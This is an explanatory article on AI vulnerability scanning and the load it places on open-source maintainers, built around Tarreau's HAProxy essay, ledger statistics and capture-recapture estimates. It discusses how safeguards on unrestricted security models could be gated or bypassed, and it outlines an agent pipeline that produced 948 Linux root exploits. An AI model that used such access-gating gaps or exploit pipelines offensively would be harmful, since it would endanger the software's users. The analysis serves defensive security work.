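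If one in a hundred GitHub developers subscribed, the company would take in $45 million a month. Tarreau also argues that security reviews cost little, since two full days of hard work on HAProxy used only a tenth of the weekly allowance on his Claude Max 20x account.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The "20x" means twenty times the usage of Anthropic's basic paid plan. If the weekly limits scale the same way, he used in two days what the basic plan allows in two weeks, though this was only a tenth of his allowance. A $20 subscription could cover occasional checks of a few files, but intensive searches like his would probably need a higher price or a subsidy.

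Tarreau suggests reserving the subscription for public work by having the model accept a local copy only if it has not diverged too far from an authorised public repository. This is technically feasible because Git gives every commit an identifier calculated from its contents and history. A company could check that the user started from a genuine HAProxy commit and then look at how much has changed.

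But the check would identify the code, not the person submitting it. An attacker could copy HAProxy's public repository in a minute and get a perfect score. Maintainers might score lower, because they often work with large unpublished changes or confidential fixes. The rule would help stop people from using the unrestricted model on stolen commercial code and programs without public source, but it would not protect HAProxy's users.

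### Checks on who is asking

A company could ask for proof of commit rights, which let a developer change a project's official code. The user would log in through GitHub, the company would confirm that the account can write to the official repository, and the looser safeguards would apply only to that project's code. This check would be much stronger than comparing files and less burdensome than requiring a selfie and a passport.

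The company would need its own list of official repositories, because anyone who copies HAProxy into a new repository has full rights over the copy. It could start with the projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz or in Anthropic's scanner, where a core maintainer has to apply. Stolen accounts and dishonest maintainers would remain dangers. In 2024, a maintainer of the XZ Utils compression project planted a backdoor in it after spending about two years gaining the trust of its developers.

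Requiring commit rights would also exclude many useful people. Most Linux kernel developers send patches by email and cannot write to the official repository. r3verii, who found the missing check in HAProxy's HTTP/3 code, was an outsider. A project could solve part of this by naming trusted contributors, but its maintainers would then have another list to manage.

Private delivery avoids the identity problem by sending the results only to the project's registered security contact, whoever asked for the scan, so an attacker who requested a scan of HAProxy would only help its developers. Anthropic's scanner already works much like this, as Stenberg found when curl's team received its findings and reproducers by email. Tarreau objects that maintainers cannot steer the search.

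Combining the two checks might satisfy him. A maintainer with proven commit rights could write the instructions and question the model afterwards. The model would run on the company's own computers and deliver reproducers only to the project. The company could keep the session open so that the model retains the context needed to draft and revise a fix. This would cost more than an automatic scan, and maintainers would have to share unpublished work with the company. It would still be much less risky than selling the same abilities to everyone for $20.

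### Responses to the essay

News and web searches up to early December 2026 found no public response to the essay from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft or GitHub, or from other maintainers and security researchers. The searches may have missed comments on forums and social networks. Tarreau does not name the maintainers who agreed with his list, so it is hard to tell how widely others share his views.

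Two days before the essay, GitHub published a piece by Wolf and Cochran, who agree with Tarreau in their title that maintainers need fixes more than they need AI bug reports. But the pilot they describe gave six projects a set of checked reports, which is closer to Anthropic's scanner than to the subscription Tarreau hopes Microsoft will sell.

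## The work left for HAProxy, and whether the bugs will run out

At the end of his essay, Tarreau returned to a list of 300 to 400 pending security reports about HAProxy that Opus and GLM had produced. Two or three of them, or one in every 100 to 200, looked serious at first glance. He called that ratio "not unusual" and wrote that the total effort is what matters.

The reports seem to come from the HAProxy team's own scans. If so, the developers knew which version of the code the models had read and could ask for reproducers, neither of which was possible with the Mythos batches. They still have hundreds of entries to go through. The workflow Tarreau wants from AI companies should improve the reports, but someone will still have to judge a long list.

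### How long the backlog could take

Tarreau did not estimate the hours, and they depend heavily on how long an average report takes. The table assumes one developer who works 40 hours a week only on these reports.

| Average time per report | Hours for 300 to 400 reports | Weeks of work | Hours per serious report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75 to 100 | About 2 | 25 to 50 |
| 1 hour | 300 to 400 | 7.5 to 10 | 100 to 200 |
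| 3 hours | 900 to 1,200 | 22.5 to 30 | 300 to 600 |

Stenberg estimates that each curl report takes hours to days, which suggests the bottom row or worse. But a developer can dismiss a duplicate in minutes, so an hour is a reasonable guess for the average.

That covers only reading the reports and deciding what to do about them. If a third of them lead to a patch, as a third of the fixes proposed for the Mythos batches did, HAProxy gets another 100 to 133 patches. At two hours each for review, testing and backporting, they would add 200 to 270 hours. The whole backlog would then take one person three to four months.

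As a rough check, HAProxy's list of known bugs shows that developers merged 794 fixes into the 3.2 branch between the release of version 3.2.3 in July 2025 and 21 October 2026, or about 50 a month. They often merge fixes in large batches, including about 70 on 25 August. At that average monthly rate, the backlog would last two to two and a half months.

Of the 794 bugs on the same list, developers rated one critical, 30 major, 301 medium and 462 minor. The team wants to fix anything that could affect long-term stability, and even a minor bug can do that, so it doesn't just deal with the two or three serious reports and delete the rest. A serious bug can also look minor at first. A report that one of HAProxy's internal safety checks was too strict might easily seem minor, yet a fault of that kind let strangers crash the program.

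Tarreau says HAProxy now has fewer bugs than older versions did, which he counts as a net gain for users, but that work on bugs slows down work on new features. He did not say by how much. Version 3.5 still came out in early December, so the slowdown probably affects what each release contains more than when it comes out.

### The three flaws of 19 November

HAProxy Technologies published its bulletin on three denial-of-service flaws less than three hours before Tarreau's essay. Two were in HTTP/2 and one in HTTP/3, and the company scored each at 7.5 out of 10.

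Yuqi Qiu and Xiang Li of Nankai University's AOSP Lab reported the first bug, which involved CONTINUATION frames. These frames carry the rest of a request's headers when the headers don't fit in one frame. Crafted CONTINUATION frames triggered an incorrect safety check. Adam Crawford reported the second, in which a request's trailers filled the buffer.

The HTTP/3 flaw had the same cause as Crawford's, and the bulletin names no reporter for it. HAProxy's developers may have found it themselves by checking their other protocol code for the same fault. Fewer sites were at risk from it, because HAProxy accepts HTTP/3 connections only if an administrator enables them. Administrators who could not update at once could switch off the affected protocol, and visitors' browsers would fall back to an older one.

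The bulletin does not mention AI, so these flaws can't be counted for or against it. But the two HTTP/2 flaws affected every branch that HAProxy still maintains, so they had survived years of use, Almond's fuzzing and probably several AI scans. Tarreau did not say whether either was already in his list of 300 to 400. If both were, the scans had found them and the developers had not had time to fix them. If neither was, two of the best available models had missed bugs that outsiders could find.

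### Unbound and BIND

HAProxy's developers are better off than those of Unbound, a program that looks up the numerical addresses behind internet names. NLnet Labs, the Dutch non-profit that makes Unbound, wrote on 17 April that handling vulnerability reports, both real and false, had become a full-time job for the entire Unbound team (NLnet Labs, 2026). It accepted that this work could make Unbound more secure, but said the team could no longer build and release new features. NLnet Labs pays no bug bounties, so people were not sending reports to earn rewards from the project.

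Many of the reports must have been right. *Unbound Nlnetlabs Unbound*, a page on the vulnerability tracker stack.watch, lists 39 published flaws in Unbound for 2026, up from two in 2025 and seven in 2024.

A team like this can't easily grow to match the work. *Maintaining the love for coding in the time of AI* (Band, 2026) describes how NLnet Labs reviews its own developers' code. A colleague reads each new feature line by line, often over several rounds, until they understand it well enough to maintain it. A new employee would need to learn the code before doing much of this reviewing.

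AI also adds to the reviewers' work by making it easier to contribute code. An outsider can now ask an agent to add a feature and submit 4,000 plausible lines of code an hour later. When NLnet Labs asks such contributors about their design choices, they can almost never answer. Band compared accepting the code to accepting a free puppy.

ISC, which makes the widely used name server BIND, has a different problem. It receives so many reports from outside that it struggles to investigate those from BIND's own maintainers. ISC's *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026) found that reports of suspected flaws stayed open for an average of seven months when they came from security researchers and 25 months when they came from maintainers. The maintainers know the code and have no reason to exaggerate, so their reports are fairly likely to be valid.

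That is a bad way to divide the work, since the best reports wait longest. AI can't be the whole reason for the wait, though, because an issue that had been open for 25 months in April 2026 dates from early 2024, before reports increased. Maintainers may also be more willing to leave their own notes open than to keep a stranger waiting.

Companies that repair their own products can move faster. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had included over five times as many patches as usual. The company had access to Mythos and employed engineers to act on what the model found.

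### How many of Anthropic's findings have maintainers fixed?

Tarreau wrote that maintainers had fixed only 0.5 per cent of 7,300 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic, which would be about 37. The true number fixed is much higher, although most remain unfixed.

His figure of 7,300 matches the number of entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a code that hides the details, so that Anthropic can later prove what it knew without revealing it to attackers in the meantime. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown of the 2 November version by the security company VulnCheck.

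| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% |
| Total | 7,349 | 100% |

Poireault also wrote that the 217 fixes were less than 0.5 per cent of all the vulnerabilities Anthropic says it has found. They are actually 0.57 per cent of that total, which is 37,966, and nobody outside Anthropic has seen most of those vulnerabilities. Tarreau's essay appeared eight days later, and he probably paired the percentage for the larger total with the smaller total.

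Another possible source for his figure is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5 per cent of all those published that year. This percentage does not measure how many flaws maintainers fixed.

Maintainers had fixed 217 of 5,083 reported flaws, or 4.3 per cent. This is the fairest comparison, as it leaves out duplicates, withdrawn entries and flaws not yet reported to them.

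Even this figure is probably too low. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard also counts 629 flaws as "patched upstream", meaning that maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is 12.4 per cent of the 5,087 flaws it counts as reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) describes the same gap and objects to VulnCheck's use of the lower number. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that VulnCheck's analysis ends with an advertisement.

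The ledger's "fixed" label probably applies only after Anthropic has published the details of a flaw. The ledger does not name a project before then, yet Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could count the projects behind the 202 entries marked fixed in September. This would also explain VulnCheck's most damning figure, that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws in the following two months. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

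VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic calls a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. It withdraws findings that repeat somebody else's known issue, and there were far fewer of those.

VulnCheck's main point still holds after these corrections. A message archived by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported about 3,500 more and maintainers had patched another 532, or roughly 650 new reports and 100 patches a month. The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four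 years to clear them.

Some of those will never need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. Many others were only weeks old. They are also less urgent than Claude's ratings imply. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. Even allowing for all this, maintainers are falling behind.

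### Whether fixing can leave nothing to attack

Tarreau is more hopeful about the long run. He called this a painful period but wrote that software is getting fixed, "so eventually there will be nothing left to be attacked". For that to happen, the number of bugs has to be finite, developers have to fix bugs faster than they add them, and users have to install the fixes.

The first condition is true of any program that nobody changes, since a finite amount of code can contain only so many bugs. But there may be so many that years of fixing make no visible difference. Researchers disagreed about this long before AI could find bugs. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, looked at how often people discovered vulnerabilities in several operating systems as the systems aged. He found no clear evidence that the vulnerabilities were running out.

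Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) found a more encouraging result in *Milk or Wine*, a study of 7.5 years of OpenBSD. They separated old code from new because bugs in new code can hide progress on the old. About 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities were already there when the study period began, and reports of these became less frequent over time. But progress was slow, and half of these old vulnerabilities lasted at least 2.6 years into the period before anyone reported them.

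OpenBSD also shows that a falling rate of bug discovery can be misleading. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter were counting bugs. People were finding fewer of the old bugs partly because the remaining ones were harder for people to find.

HAProxy's 3.2 branch allows a similar test, because a maintenance branch receives fixes but few new features. Developers merged about 560 fixes into it from 9 July 2025 to the end of June 2026, or 48 a month. From July to 21 October 2026 they merged about 235, or 64 a month. More than a year after the branch's release, the bugs were not visibly running out. AI tools were making the search more thorough during this time, so the rise doesn't mean that the code got worse.

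The Linux kernel gives the most striking evidence. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated search on the latest version, after a year in which maintainers had fixed record numbers of flaws. It looked for bugs that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, described the stages:

1. One group of agents chose the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of the code.
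2. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 of them.
4. Further agents tested which of these gave full control. After grouping results with the same cause, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.
5. The system wrote a patch for each one.

The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per vulnerability. Multiplying 948 by 14 would not give a reliable total for the whole kernel, because the agents picked the 7 per cent where such flaws were most likely to matter. But the kernel clearly still had a great many vulnerabilities after thousands of people had been searching it with AI all year.

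OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that maintainers are patching these flaws quickly, which is good news for Tarreau. But it also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Each new model may therefore find bugs that earlier ones missed, and a project that has dealt with everything Opus 5.5 can find may have to start again with its successor.

### Adding bugs and removing them

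Fixing bugs faster does not by itself bring their number to zero, because developers keep adding new ones. If they add *b* bugs a year and fix a fraction *f* of those present each year, the number settles at *b* ÷ *f*, where they fix as many as they add.

As a made-up example, a project that adds 100 bugs a year and fixes a quarter of its existing bugs each year will settle at 400 unfixed bugs. If AI helps it fix half of them each year, the number settles at 200. If developers also use AI to write code twice as fast and add 200 bugs a year, the number returns to 400. It reaches zero only if they stop adding bugs.

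Tarreau's best reply is that the same tools can find bugs before a release, which would reduce *b*. He already uses Opus 5.5 to check sensitive changes and write regression tests. In the long run, this could help HAProxy more than clearing the backlog, because a bug caught before release needs no CVE, backports or urgent message to users.

On the other hand, every fix can introduce a new bug. OpenAI's 948 patches need reviewers who know the affected parts of the kernel. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person nearly six months. OpenAI's security researchers also review the patches, and they have reason to be careful. In an early test, 20 of 200 apparently successful attacks had used an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to be testing, so patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped them.

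### Fixes that users do not install

Fixes also have to reach users. The November flaws affect three branches that no longer receive fixes (2.7, 2.9 and 3.1), so anyone still running one of them has to move to a newer branch. Anthropic likewise warns on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed.

Some users can't update by themselves. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarised a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. According to the paper, an application may contain many open-source components, each of which needs its own patch and new release, in sequence. A flaw in a small library can therefore stay in a finished product long after the library's maintainer has fixed it.

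Rescorla thought this could make bug-hunting counterproductive. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who hasn't installed the fix. He thought this risk outweighed the benefit if attackers were unlikely to find the same flaw by themselves.

That part of his argument has become much weaker, because people with similar AI tools now keep finding the same bugs. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic decided to shorten the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the change takes effect in 2027, and Anthropic made it because others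 are more likely to rediscover the same flaws.

The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon know about the bug anyway. But it will be hard on small teams, which already leave most of the bugs Anthropic reports unpatched, and it won't make users update faster.

Frequent rediscovery does support a more modest version of Tarreau's claim. To make attacks difficult, HAProxy's developers only have to remove the bugs that an attacker with a current model would find at a reasonable cost, and get users to install the fixes. They could achieve this until a better model comes out. Attackers also ignore most flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, although it could count only attacks that somebody had noticed.

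### Estimating how many bugs remain

Developers can estimate how many bugs they haven't found with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in the next catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Two bug-finding tools can take the place of the two catches. If the first finds *A* real bugs, the second finds *B*, and *M* bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is *A* × *B* ÷ *M*. With invented figures of 100 bugs for the first tool and 50 for the second, the answer depends entirely on the overlap:

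| Bugs on both lists | Estimated total | Different bugs found | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 × 50 ÷ 25 = 200 | 125 | 75 |
| 49 | 100 × 50 ÷ 49 = about 102 | 101 | About 1 |

In the first row, the first tool found only half of the bugs that the second tool found, so it has probably found only half of all the bugs. In the second row, it found nearly all of the bugs that the second tool found, so few bugs seem to be left to find.

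The second row resembles what Tarreau saw when GLM-5.3 found about half as many candidates as Opus 5.5 and at least one real bug that Opus had missed. His results are not enough to conclude that HAProxy has one bug left, because he did not publish the overlap, and "at least one" could mean one or twenty. He also counted candidates, while the method needs confirmed bugs. The two models may well report different false positives, which would lower the overlap and make the estimate too high.

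Even with perfect counts, the estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Language models are trained on much of the same public code and published vulnerabilities, so they tend to find the same mistakes and miss the same difficult ones.

Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. Each of two tools has an 80 per cent chance of finding any easy bug and a 10 per cent chance of finding any hard one. On average:

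- Each tool finds 80 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, for a total of 90.
- Both tools find 64 of the same easy bugs and one of the same hard ones, for an overlap of 65.
- The estimated total is 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125.

The real total is 200. Neither tool copied the other, and they found so many of the same bugs only because both were good at finding the same kind. If neither could find any of the hard bugs, the estimate would be 100 and the developers would think they had found nearly all the bugs.

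Anthropic's 1,654 duplicates show how often one company's models can arrive at the same bug, but they are weak evidence of how many different bugs remain. Overlap between unrelated groups is better evidence. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws from OpenAI's kernel run. If those people had found the flaws independently, searches outside OpenAI had found about a third of the flaws of this kind and missed the other two thirds. The share they missed is probably larger, because they mostly used similar models and the easiest bugs are the most likely to appear on both lists.

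To get a better estimate, HAProxy's developers should compare their AI-generated list with bugs that people found by very different methods, such as fuzzing, user crash reports or a specialist's reading of the protocol rules. They could start by searching the 300 to 400 pending reports for bugs that outsiders have reported since the scans. Two or three matches would prove little, but after recording matches for a year, the developers would know roughly how much the models miss.
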